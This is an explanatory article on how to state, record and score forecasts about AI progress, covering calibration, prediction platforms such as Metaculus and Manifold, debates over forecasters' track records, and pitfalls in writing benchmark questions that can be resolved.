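# Recording and scoring personal forecasts of AI progress on prediction platforms

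## What it means to put a forecast about AI on record

A forecast is a probability that someone gives to an outcome before anyone knows the result, or a spread of probabilities over the possible values if the outcome is a quantity or a date. Most people who follow artificial intelligence have many expectations about it but write none of them down. Putting a forecast on record means stating it as a number, dating it, and agreeing beforehand on how to decide what happened. Prediction platforms are websites and tools that store these forecasts, record the outcomes and compute scores.

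The practice owes much to research on political judgment. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, observed that prominent pundits have learned to appear to take risks by saying dramatic things that nobody can check, because they leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood. Participants in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments had to attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes in well-defined periods.

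### From a claim to a forecast

A claim like "AI will soon do most programming" needs to be made more specific before it can be scored. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. Unlike most such claims, this one had a percentage and a deadline, but people still could not agree on whether it came true.

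In September 2025 The Information, a technology news outlet, asked Anthropic's own chatbot about Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, and the chatbot graded it F. The following month Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* attributed much of the dispute to differences over which code to count. The AI share at Anthropic was probably about 50% for code merged into a shared code base, and probably closer to 90% for all useful code, including scripts run once and discarded. By March 2026, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) said 90% might well be right for code in general, although the blogger had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it.

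Nobody had measured the share of all code that AI writes. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* reports that Anthropic's finance chief put the company's share at "90%-plus" in 2026. It also lists figures from other firms, but these variously cover new code, shipped code and AI-assisted work. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure alongside a survey in which technology professionals said that, on average, 42% of their 2025 code was AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted.

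To turn the loose claim into a forecast, the forecaster first has to replace "most programming" with something countable. One candidate is the pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base. GitHub, the largest host of such code, reported that AI agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026). "Most" can then mean that AI agents start more than half of pull requests.

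A forecast also needs a date. Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner, quoted in Econlib (2015), call a forecast without a time frame absurd, and note that people make them anyway because speaker and listener share a rough idea of the period meant. That shared idea fades, so "soon" here can be replaced with a specific date, September 2027.

The source that settles the question matters as much as the event. The 2026 edition of Octoverse, GitHub's yearly report, which @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) describes, came out on 28 October and excluded spam, GitHub staff and identifiable bots. A different source would give a very different number. Amplifying (2026), a company that tracks coding agents, sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests and found a visible sign of an agent in 17.8% of them. A forecaster using that sample should give a much lower probability of the share passing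 one half.

The forecast also needs a numerical probability, because people interpret verbal ones differently. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites a survey of 1,700 people in which most took "a real possibility" to mean anything from about 20% to 80%. Amodei gave no probability, so Redwood Research had to infer one and settled on roughly 65% for the six-month mark. For the GitHub question, suppose the forecaster says 85%, because the share more than doubled in half a year and needs about ten more points in the next twelve months. The forecaster doesn't go higher because GitHub could change its definition or the trend could stall.

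Last, a time stamp. An 85% given in December 2026 is a real commitment, while the same number given a week before the report comes out may be worth very little. The finished forecast looks like this:

> AI agents will have started more than 50% of the pull requests that users create on GitHub in September 2027, according to GitHub's Octoverse 2027 report. If GitHub publishes no such figure by 31 December 2027, the question is void. Probability: 85%. Recorded 5 December 2026.

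A forecast about AI starting pull requests is narrower than a claim about AI doing programming, because starting a pull request is only part of the work. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. Anyone who cares about the broader claim will need several forecasts to cover it.

One personal web page gives a 70% probability that AI-generated code will account for more than 30% of commits (saved changes) in GitHub's 50 most-starred repositories by the end of 2026. The forecast specifies the event, date and probability, but its rule for settling the outcome is weak. The rule counts any commit that one can "reasonably" attribute to AI, partly by its style, so two honest judges could reach different totals.

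### Questions and their resolution

The GitHub forecast answers a yes/no question, so a single probability is enough. Ren and co-authors likewise gave an 85% probability that an AI system would score above 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, by the end of August 2026.

A numerical question has a quantity or a date as its answer. One could ask what the GitHub share will be instead of whether it will pass 50%. A forecaster might answer with a median of 61% and a range of 44% to 78% that should contain the true figure nine times in ten. If the spread is bell-shaped, about 85% of it lies above 50%, so the numerical answer includes a yes/no forecast along with much other information. A question on the platform Metaculus, *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), asks for the date by which an AI will get more than 80% of contest programming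 problems right on the first attempt. In July 2025, the combined forecast of 140 people, which Metaculus calls the community prediction, had a median of April 2027. The middle half of the probability ran from July 2025 to November 2029, leaving a one-in-four chance of a later date.

Resolution is the decision on what the outcome was, and resolution criteria are the rules, written in advance, for making that decision. Some questions never get an answer. LordNPython (2023), in *When will a free and public AI be able to write working*, asked Metaculus users to predict when a freely available AI would first be able to produce a working program at least 50,000 lines long. The question drew 38 forecasters but was "annulled" a year later, so they learned nothing from it about their accuracy.

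### Calibration and discrimination

One resolved question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Wharton's leadership centre published an account of a commentator who called a forecast "wrong" because a law survived, though the forecast had given the law a 25% chance of surviving. Events with a 25% chance should happen one time in four. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts and involves looking for two different qualities.

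Mara and Tom, two hypothetical forecasters, answer the same twenty yes/no questions about AI. Mara says 50% to every question, while Tom says 95% to ten and 5% to the other ten. Ten of the events happen, eight that Tom put at 95% and two that he put at 5%.

Mara gave each of twenty events a 50% chance, and ten of them happened. Mara is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but these forecasts don't help anyone tell which ten to expect. Mara lacks discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Tom is good at this but overconfident, since events given a 95% chance happened only 80% of the time. Most people would rather have Tom's forecasts, and would do best to read each 95% as about 80%.

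In an interview published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, one speaker remarks that calibration is easy for someone who gives everything a 50% chance. This works only if about half the events happen, as they did for Mara, but a forecaster can arrange that by tossing a coin to decide whether to word each question as "will" or "will not". Easy questions also make a forecaster's record look better. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the example of someone who looks impressively calibrated by repeatedly assigning a 50% chance to heads on a fair coin.

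A count of hits is hard to judge without knowing how confident the forecasters were. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions and lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were near-certainties. Open Philanthropy found that most of the old long-range forecasts it examined also didn't state how confident the forecaster was.

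### Bets, survey answers, market prices and scenarios

A bet is a less precise record than a stated probability because it shows only which side of the odds a person is on. Someone who backs the GitHub event at even money presumably thinks it more likely than not, but could put the probability at 55% or 95%.

Survey respondents may form their opinions on the spot. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts about human-level AI in two ways. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the median answer was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 for the full automation of every occupation, though the two should be much the same. A forecaster with a track record (a list of resolved forecasts with their scores) has some reason to notice such a conflict and fix it. The distinction between survey answers and forecasts is not sharp,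 though, since Alexander later graded the experts' answers on narrower milestones much as one would grade forecasts.

Buyers and sellers set a market price together, so it isn't any one person's forecast. In June 2026, traders on Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model at the end of 2026?* priced Anthropic at 62%, with the outcome to be settled by LiveBench, a public ranking. Perhaps no single trader believed that number, and it doesn't measure how good any one of them is at forecasting.

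A scenario is one detailed story of how events might unfold, and its authors don't necessarily think it is the most likely one. For example, *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, one *AI 2027* author gives a median of 2029 for the full automation of coding and another gives the early 2030s, both later than in the scenario.

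### Why people want such records for AI

People's memories of their own forecasts are unreliable. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students in Israel to give probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's trip to either China or the Soviet Union, and later unexpectedly asked them to recall those probabilities. About three-quarters generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The effect was much weaker for events that had not happened.

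Later work suggests that hindsight bias may depend a good deal on how the question is asked. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found that people rated an outcome about 50% likely before learning that it had occurred and 63% likely afterwards, even when told to ignore what they now knew. But when the researchers removed the outcome from the page and asked again, people who had already seen it went back to about 49%. A time-stamped forecast avoids the problem because it records the estimate before the outcome is known.

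Old claims about AI show a second reason. Open Philanthropy quotes a forecast from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that passes IQ tests and can do nothing else. Under a generous enough reading, the claim could hardly fail. Recent claims can be just as open to interpretation. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Eric Schmidt's statement that world-class AI mathematicians would "likely" emerge within a year. Julian Schrittwieser's forecast that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 at least has a length of time and a deadline that someone could check.

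In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) complained that people avoid making predictions about AI that could be refuted. They say "AIs can never reason" rather than that no AI will ever beat a human at Go. They say AI will be as smart as people with PhDs rather than that it will pass Berkeley's PhD qualifying exam. Carlini wanted predictions that were refutable and also calibrated, so that people who turned out wrong could see whether they had been confidently wrong or only guessing. He therefore built a questionnaire with about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. Half were yes/no questions, which respondents answered with a probability. For the other half, they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Those who left an address would get a reminder of their answers each January from 2026 to 2030.

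The answers were informative before any question had resolved. One question was what share of human entrants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found the 90% ranges so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the true figure, whatever it was. Anyone could have guaranteed a correct range by answering "0 to 100%". So many misses on one question might be bad luck, since even careful forecasters sometimes all miss together. But Carlini reports the same overconfidence across all the questions, and well-calibrated forecasters cannot keep missing half the time with 90% ranges.

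Shared questions also let people with rival views of AI test those views against the same events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group should not change their minds much over one coding test where their predictions were too high, but that some individuals might have to because they started from different beliefs.

It is less clear how much such a test can prove. If Tom's 95% and 5% forecasts had been accurate, he would have had only about a one in sixty chance of four or more misses in twenty, so his four misses look like strong evidence of overconfidence. But that figure assumes the twenty questions are independent, and questions about AI seldom are. Alexander noticed, for example, that Metaculus users' dates for an easier and a harder version of general AI moved earlier and later more or less together. If Tom's four misses all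 came from one delayed model, they are closer to one mistake than to four, and nobody can rerun the year to find out how often that model would have been late.

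## How groups record forecasts on a platform

A dated spreadsheet is enough to record a forecast. Prediction platforms add reminders, other people's forecasts and automatic scores. They differ in who sees a forecast, who can change it and who decides the outcome. These differences would affect how each platform handled the GitHub forecast above, an 85% chance that AI agents will start more than half of the pull requests in September 2027.

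### One question on five platforms

PredictionBook, which opened in 2009, was an early public site for recording forecasts. A forecaster entered a statement, a date and a probability such as 85%. Other users could add their own probabilities, and after the date someone would mark the statement right or wrong. *Predictionbook*, by MrHen, Nesov and gwern, reports more than 8,300 recorded statements, but a few people supplied a large part of them. Gwern, who wrote the essay *Prediction Markets* under that pseudonym, had entered 1,628 predictions when the whole site held about 4,258. The code page, Bellroy's *PredictionBook*, has been read-only since January 2024, so a new group would do better to use another platform.

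Its closest successor is Fatebook, a free tool that a small charity launched in 2023. According to *Introducing Fatebook*, the forecaster opens a new tab, types the question and presses enter. Fatebook reads the date from the wording and keeps the forecast private unless the forecaster shares it. If the forecaster posts the question in Slack, a workplace chat service, everyone in the channel can add a probability. On the question's date, Fatebook emails the forecaster a reminder to resolve it as yes, no or ambiguous. For the GitHub question, that means opening the Octoverse report and clicking a button. Former PredictionBook users can import their forecasts. The maker has told users he no longer spends much time on Fatebook, which is a reason to keep a copy of anything stored there.

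Metaculus is slower and stricter. Authors submit draft questions, staff decide whether to publish them, and only staff can resolve them. Metaculus' *Question writing* guide says that staff normally reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The GitHub question would probably pass, but the one about AI-written commits in 50 popular repositories probably would not, because someone would have to judge the style of the code. Once a question is open, users enter probabilities and revise them as often as they like. Metaculus combines these into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If most of the older forecasts are 70% and most of this week's are 90%, the community prediction will lean towards 90%. The platform is still busy, and in May 2026 Metaculus announced a summer tournament for forecasting bots.

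On Manifold, people trade with play money. Anyone can create a question, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability. If the GitHub question trades at 60%, a trader who believes the probability is 85% will buy, because each share costs 0.60 and is worth 0.85 to them. Their buying pushes the price up. The creator usually decides the outcome, which allows questions that Metaculus would turn down. One market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, had a price of 67% on a "mainstream narrative shift". In another, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI*, one item was whether a language model would beat the creator at chess. The creator later had to add their own chess rating, about 1900, and was still posting clarifications in May 2026.

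On Manifold, the creator of the GitHub question might need a moderator's help to void it if GitHub publishes no figure. In 2024 Manifold stopped creators from voiding markets in typical cases, because traders had been cashing out profits that disappeared from their accounts when a market was voided, according to an announcement that a reader quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The reader complained that this would hurt "if A, then B" questions, which have to be void when A doesn't happen. The GitHub question has the same structure.

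The yearly AI Digest survey is a form with one closing date. The organisers choose the questions, so the GitHub forecast could appear only if they also thought of it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covered benchmark scores, company revenues, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. People could answer any number of the questions until 25 January 2026.

The previous year's form drew 413 forecasters. Questions from it also appeared on Metaculus, where a saved copy of Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows three to five forecasters on each. On one question, about whether OpenAI would rate a model as highly persuasive, the community prediction had moved by 18 percentage points in a week with only four people forecasting. A community prediction from so few people is worth little, so anyone quoting one should check the number of forecasters first.

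### How the design affects the record

People will enter more forecasts if they can keep them private, especially forecasts that concern colleagues or that might look foolish, but outsiders then can't tell whether they are seeing all of them. Someone with forty private forecasts could look very accurate by publishing only the best ten, whereas a public platform would also show the failures.

Survey respondents could choose whether to appear by name on the AI Digest leaderboard. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project who chose to be named came 10th, 16th and 41st, but these ranks don't show how their unnamed colleagues did. People should decide whether to be named before the results come in, since otherwise mainly those who did well will give their names.

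Seeing other people's forecasts makes a person's own forecast more accurate but less informative about what that person thinks. Metaculus staff have acknowledged that a user who always copied the community prediction would get a high accuracy score. For this reason, Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, and Fatebook lets the person asking hide everyone else's answers. A group that wants its members' independent views should hide the answers at first so that members don't just follow the most senior one.

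Continual updating changes what a score means. *Predictions*, one person's public ledger, gives two Brier scores for the same five resolved forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The forecasts score 0.263 as first signed, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and 0.158 as later updated, which is clearly better. Five forecasts are too few to settle which score is closer to the truth, but the first measures foresight, while the second also rewards keeping up with the news.

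Some contests avoid the problem by ranking entrants only on the forecasts that stand on a set date. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* used the forecasts that stood on 17 January to rank entrants for its $10,000 prize pool. Entrants could keep updating after that, but only for the site's ordinary leaderboards. The AI Digest survey for 2025 had a related problem because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the form was open, so the organisers also ranked the 138 people who answered before the announcement separately from the 275 who answered after it.

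The person who resolves a question should have nothing to gain from the answer. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project answered the 2025 survey but stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, because he was also in charge of resolution and had chosen the scoring method. Metaculus makes resolution more independent by leaving it to staff, but their time is limited. Its 15-minute rule favours events that are easy to check, although staff make exceptions for questions they consider important.

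*The near-term potential of AI forecasting for public use* argues that contests discourage people from explaining their forecasts, presumably because an explanation helps their rivals. A team can still score a probability recorded without a reason, but if they reread it a year later, they won't learn much about why it was wrong.

### A routine for a team

Suppose six colleagues want to record their forecasts about AI for 2027. The process below would take each of them about four hours over the year, and somewhat longer for the person in charge of resolving the questions.

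1. In the first week of January, everyone proposes four questions. The group keeps about fifteen, preferring those on which members disagree and which one person could settle in 15 minutes. The GitHub question qualifies if Octoverse comes out in October again. Questions that the team can influence should stay out. One Fatebook user gives a high probability to finishing a task by the end of the day and then finishes it to protect the score, which is a good way to get work done but a poor test of foresight.
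2. One person takes charge of resolution and writes down the source that will settle each question. This person either doesn't forecast or stays off the ranking.
3. By 15 January, everyone enters a probability and a one-sentence reason for each question, with the other answers hidden. The person in charge copies everything into a dated spreadsheet that nobody edits afterwards.
4. The group then reveals the answers and spends an hour on the widest gaps. If one member gives the GitHub event 40% and another gives it 90%, they may disagree about AI agents, or only about how GitHub will count them. Anyone who changes their mind enters a second number and leaves the first in place.
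5. On the first Monday of April, July and October, everyone spends a quarter of an hour updating. With fixed dates, nobody gains by checking the news every morning.
6. When a question comes due, the person in charge resolves it and saves a copy of the source. Disputed cases go to someone outside the team, who can declare a question void.
7. In January 2028, the team scores the first answers and the last ones separately, and rereads the reasons.

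Fatebook can handle most of this. One regular user finds its Slack posts so bulky that adding several to a channel feels awkward, so the website is better for the January batch. Numerical questions can go straight into the spreadsheet.

Most such projects probably fail at the sixth step. Gwern describes WrongTomorrow, a site for registering and judging pundits' predictions, whose moderation fell further behind until its owner switched off the server. Some of its predictions survived because Gwern had copied them to PredictionBook, whose own development has since stopped. Naming one responsible person and keeping a separate copy of the forecasts are easy precautions.

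### Lists compiled from public statements

Many of the people who most influence opinion about AI don't use these platforms. Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, has collected their public statements every year since 2023. Taylor began by setting an email reminder for the due date of each AI prediction that turned up. Each new list also includes verdicts on older predictions that have come due.

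Taylor assessed eleven predictions about 2025 in that year's list, rating one correct, one partially correct and nine false or mostly false. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, who said that no system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks. Most of the incorrect predictions overestimated AI progress, but Taylor points out that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress. A reader of the 2023 list had complained that it left out people who gave general AI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2027. Taylor replied that long timelines had seemed like the default view, and added two people who held them.

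Only one of the eleven predictions came with a probability, so the other ten can't be scored. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. None of the models did, so Taylor marked the prediction false.

Compiling other people's forecasts also introduces errors that the forecasters would not make themselves. A user called Testingthewaters had predicted that research would produce a small, continually learning model at the level of GPT-4. Taylor first marked this as false. The user pointed out that the prediction had a deadline of 1 February 2026, which had not yet passed, and a probability of about 75%, which Taylor had left out. Taylor moved it to the 2026 section, but another copy of *2025 in AI predictions* still shows the old verdict. A reader also disputed Taylor's verdict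 of "false" on Amodei's 90% prediction, again over how to measure code.

In March 2026 a LessWrong post, *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, proposed a site that would collect predictions from Metaculus, Manifold and similar platforms, as well as from interviews, posts and podcasts. Anyone could submit a prediction, and moderators would check it. Readers could look up a laboratory head or well-known forecaster and see everything that person had predicted, whether or not they had agreed to take part. *Forecasting and Prediction* notes that Metaculus already tracks some public figures' predictions, but the proposal's author finds existing tools surprisingly hard to search by person. The author had tried to build the site with an AI coding tool but found it too much for one sitting.

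The weak point is the treatment of vague predictions. The author observes that people currently benefit from being vague, and suggests either making such statements precise or giving a rough impression of whether the person got it right, flagged as uncertain. Moderators who make a statement precise are scoring their own wording, and those who go by impressions are relying on the kind of judgement that forecasting records were supposed to replace. The author raises two other risks: readers may defer to whoever has the best record instead of thinking about the arguments, and someone could build a good record and then use it to mislead people at a critical moment. A modest version that collected only dated, checkable claims, and told each speaker before publishing a verdict, would avoid much of the trouble but leave out many of the most influential statements.

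The risk of bias is greatest when a list covers a single person. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which collected old statements by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for some two decades. The post did not explain how Garfinkel had found the examples, and he later acknowledged that readers should take their origin into account. They came from earlier reading that had left him with a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record.

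### Whether critics owe a forecast of their own

A month before Garfinkel's post, there was an argument on LessWrong about Yudkowsky's forecasting record. In the spring of 2022, Metaculus users began predicting that a weak form of general AI would arrive several years sooner than they had thought, partly in response to Gato, a single DeepMind system that could both chat and play games. Yudkowsky mocked them on Twitter for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions," toward views that others had reached six years before. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a Metaculus user objected that Yudkowsky had no published forecasts to compare with those of Metaculus users. The critic likened him to a pundit who keeps warning of a recession, never says when, and takes credit each time the market falls. By the critic's standard, a track record needs forecasts that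 are recorded in advance, unambiguous, numerical, and numerous enough to rule out luck and selective memory.

Yudkowsky's complaint rests on a sound principle. A forecaster who can tell which way a probability will move should move it now. Suppose someone gives general AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, but thinks there is an 80% chance of saying 45% next year and a 20% chance of saying 20%. Those future answers average 40%, so this person should say 40% today. A long series of moves in one direction therefore looks suspicious.

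A large shift in a forecast isn't proof of a mistake. One Metaculus forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026 after Gato, and explained why in the discussion. The question required a single system to handle both language and games, and the main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build one. Gato removed that doubt. Someone who had considered only how capable AI was would have had no reason to change the date.

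Yudkowsky's defenders said that he had never claimed to be a great forecaster in general. They argued that he had said one estimate on one very hard question was wrong, and that a physicist can do that without first beating Metaculus on a hundred other topics. The critic partly conceded the point and changed "claimed" to "implied" in the post. The defenders added that Yudkowsky had publicly said his median for general AI seemed to fall well before 2050, and that by one account the Metaculus date had then moved from 2052 to 2035. That is some evidence in his favour, but "well before 2050" covers so many possible dates that it is hard to say how much.

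Yudkowsky had said that he wasn't more specific because he thought naming years harmed clear thinking and feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. He also worried about how such dates would affect people's mental health. The critic answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that without a test Yudkowsky couldn't know how good his intuitions were. Another defence was that a public figure in AI safety gains nothing by naming dates, because if they are right everyone is dead, and if they are wrong opponents will use them for ridicule. But Yudkowsky was already famous for predicting disaster, so being vague about the date did little to protect him from ridicule.

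Yudkowsky then joined the discussion and claimed a success. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, which implied that it would move again, and in May it did. One reader replied that if the forecast hadn't moved, he could have said he was only asking a question. Another estimated an 80% chance of a further five-year shift at some point within three years, so predicting one took little skill. This exchange is probably the best argument for the critic's side, because Yudkowsky had only implied a forecast and could decide afterwards what it had been.

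By the end, the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. A defender called it "a totally fair request" that Yudkowsky record his forecast for the disputed question, and objected only to calling him a con artist if he didn't. The critic said that even a range of dates posted on some other site would be a huge improvement. As a general rule, it seems right that a person who says a particular forecast is wrong should say what the right one is, in a form that someone can score later. They don't need to record a hundred forecasts on other subjects unless they claim to be better forecasters in general.

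A bet can provide such a record, though a limited one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had argued with Yudkowsky about the pace of progress, managed to agree on only one bet with him. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as 16%, he had given the event twice Christiano's probability, so someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now favour him by two to one. If no AI had succeeded, that person should have favoured Christiano only slightly, by 92 to 84. Christiano had expected the result to be mostly noise and had wanted bets more central to their disagreement.

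The two men found it hard to state that disagreement in a form they could bet on. Metaculus users had similar trouble with their main question about general AI. It contained ambiguities that could have prevented anyone from resolving it, until the forecaster Matthew Barnett proposed clearer criteria.

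## Writing questions about AI that can be settled

A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than they look because one model can get several different scores on the same benchmark. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as the joint product of the model, the version of the benchmark, the instructions and tools, the computing budget, the grader and the date. Resolution criteria need to specify everything on that list except the model. They also need to name the source that will settle the question and what happens if that source stops publishing.

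The AI Digest survey for 2025 had unusually detailed criteria, and its organisers still ran into trouble on most of the questions.

### Versions, attempts and cost

OSWorld tests whether an AI system can do simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. The survey question asked for the best score by the end of 2025. In July 2025 a major update changed most of the tasks. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* copied the survey question, and a trader on that market compared scores on the old tasks and the new "Verified" ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28% to about 36%, while OpenAI's computer-using agent fell from 36% to about 31%. The two systems had swapped places, so no simple correction could turn old scores into new ones.

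Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the question, told the traders he would use scores on the original tasks. If the benchmark's makers had no such score, he would make his best estimate or void the question. The traders eventually concluded that scores on the new tasks counted. Epoch AI first published a final result of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which moved the answer from the market's 60–70% band to its 70–80% band. The change also moved AI from clearly below to just above the 72.4% that human testers had scored on the original tasks. Epoch AI may have changed the result because the leaderboard showed only one class of system by default, whereas the criteria counted any AI system.

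For Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, the organisers avoided this problem by specifying the tasks as first published in August 2024. However, everyone may stop running a fixed version. If a question accepts any version, one easy batch of problems could decide it. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes such a question about LiveCodeBench Pro, whose programming problems change over time. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025, so the answer can't be lower than 33%, even if every later set is harder.

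The number of attempts can matter as much as the version. Some developers let a model try a task many times and count only the best try. The survey's criteria ruled this out for OSWorld, because the human testers had one try and couldn't see their scores. The criteria allowed it for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, because the human experts there could see their scores as they worked. The best RE-Bench result at the end of 2024 came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given 128 half-hour attempts at each task.

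Even "one attempt" needs a definition. A trader in the OSWorld market asked whether a system that explores ten branches partway through a task has made ten attempts. The trader decided it had made one, since only one branch reaches the end and nothing checks the branches against the right answer. That seems reasonable, but someone betting the other way could have argued that it had made ten.

The organisers also limited computing costs to what a human would earn for the same work. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, which copies a question from the 2026 survey, explains how to calculate this limit when the AI solves only some of the problems. Suppose there are ten problems, and paying people to solve them would cost $100 for the cheapest, $200 for the next, and so on up to $1,000. If an AI system solves four, the limit starts with the wages for the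 cheapest four, which total $1,000. Each of the six unsolved problems adds $400, the highest cost among those four, for another $2,400. The system's score counts if the whole run cost no more than $3,400.

The rule is fair, but a resolver can apply it only if developers publish their costs. A system called CoAct-1 reportedly scored 60.76% on OSWorld with no dollar cost given, and the trader who found it assumed that it qualified.

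### Sources, dates and starting points

Two honest evaluators can get different scores from the same model. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the survey's starting figure for OpenAI's o3 model was about 24%, based on OpenAI's own tests. The final result came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%. A forecaster who expected a gain of 15 points would have written 39% using OpenAI's figure, but about 34% using Epoch AI's.

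The RE-Bench question asked about the "original 7" tasks, but the organisers settled it at 1.13 using a Gemini 3 Pro result that covered only five. A score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. If the model had averaged 0.5 on the other two tasks, its score on all seven would have been 0.95, and if it had averaged 1.5, 1.24. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* had separate bands for 0.8–1.0, 1.0–1.2 and 1.2–1.4, so the missing tasks could have moved the winning band up or down.

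Out-of-date background figures distort forecasts, even though they don't change the outcome of a question. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The OpenAI figure dated from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have written $14.1 billion, when their belief implied $19.2 billion. Both numbers are far below the answer, $30.4 billion, but the outdated figure would have lowered the person's forecast by about a quarter.

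Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge a similar slip on Cybench in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. They had told respondents the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. They also had to change how they would settle the revenue question, which asked for publicly reported revenue. xAI had since bought the social network X, which brought in revenue unrelated to xAI's AI products, so they said they would estimate its AI revenue instead.

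Question writers should specify what has to happen by the cut-off date. A company may release a model in December that nobody tests until February. In the 2026 survey, the resolver may count such a late result if the delay gave the model no unfair advantage. For poll questions, the criteria should name the months. The 2025 survey asked what percentage of Americans would call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem "by December 31st". Gallup publishes this figure monthly, and the answer of about 0.6% depended on which months were averaged.

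### When a measure disappears

At the end of 2024, OpenAI rated its models' dangers in four categories, including the ability to persuade people. The survey asked how likely OpenAI was to rate a model "high" on persuasion during 2025, and the median answer was 40%. In April OpenAI replaced its rating system and dropped the category, so the organisers voided the question.

They were less consistent about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May they announced that they would void this question too, because the new system tracked the danger differently, but they later settled it as "yes". This was defensible, because Epoch AI thought that GPT-5.2 had met the old standard by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. But the choice affected respondents' scores. The median forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the answer is "yes"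 and no score if the question is void.

Voiding a question isn't always neutral, because a company might drop a measure just when its next result would be embarrassing, and people who had forecast that result would get no credit. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, a question about a company's own ratings should name a replacement source if there is one. In the Manifold copy of the 2026 question about OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test that OpenAI runs itself, the latest official version counts if OpenAI changes the tasks, and the question is void if OpenAI publishes no results in 2026. Lifland has the final say.

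With hindsight, the organisers could have written the OSWorld question like this:

> Of the 369 OSWorld tasks published in April 2024, what is the highest percentage completed by any AI system released by 31 December 2025? The system gets one attempt per task and may cost no more than a human's wages for the same work. The source is the OSWorld leaderboard as it stands on 31 January 2026. The question is void if the leaderboard lists no result on the original tasks from after 30 June 2025.

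Almost anyone could settle this question in a few minutes. But it might well have been void, and then nobody would have learned from it how good AI had become at using computers.

### How much the measurements can bear

Good criteria can't make up for weak measurements. Costa wanted to forecast AI milestones from public data, but found that the data couldn't support such forecasts without strong assumptions. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 events up to 12 August 2026. The events are 62 model releases, 62 test results, and 20 others such as corrections and changes of method.

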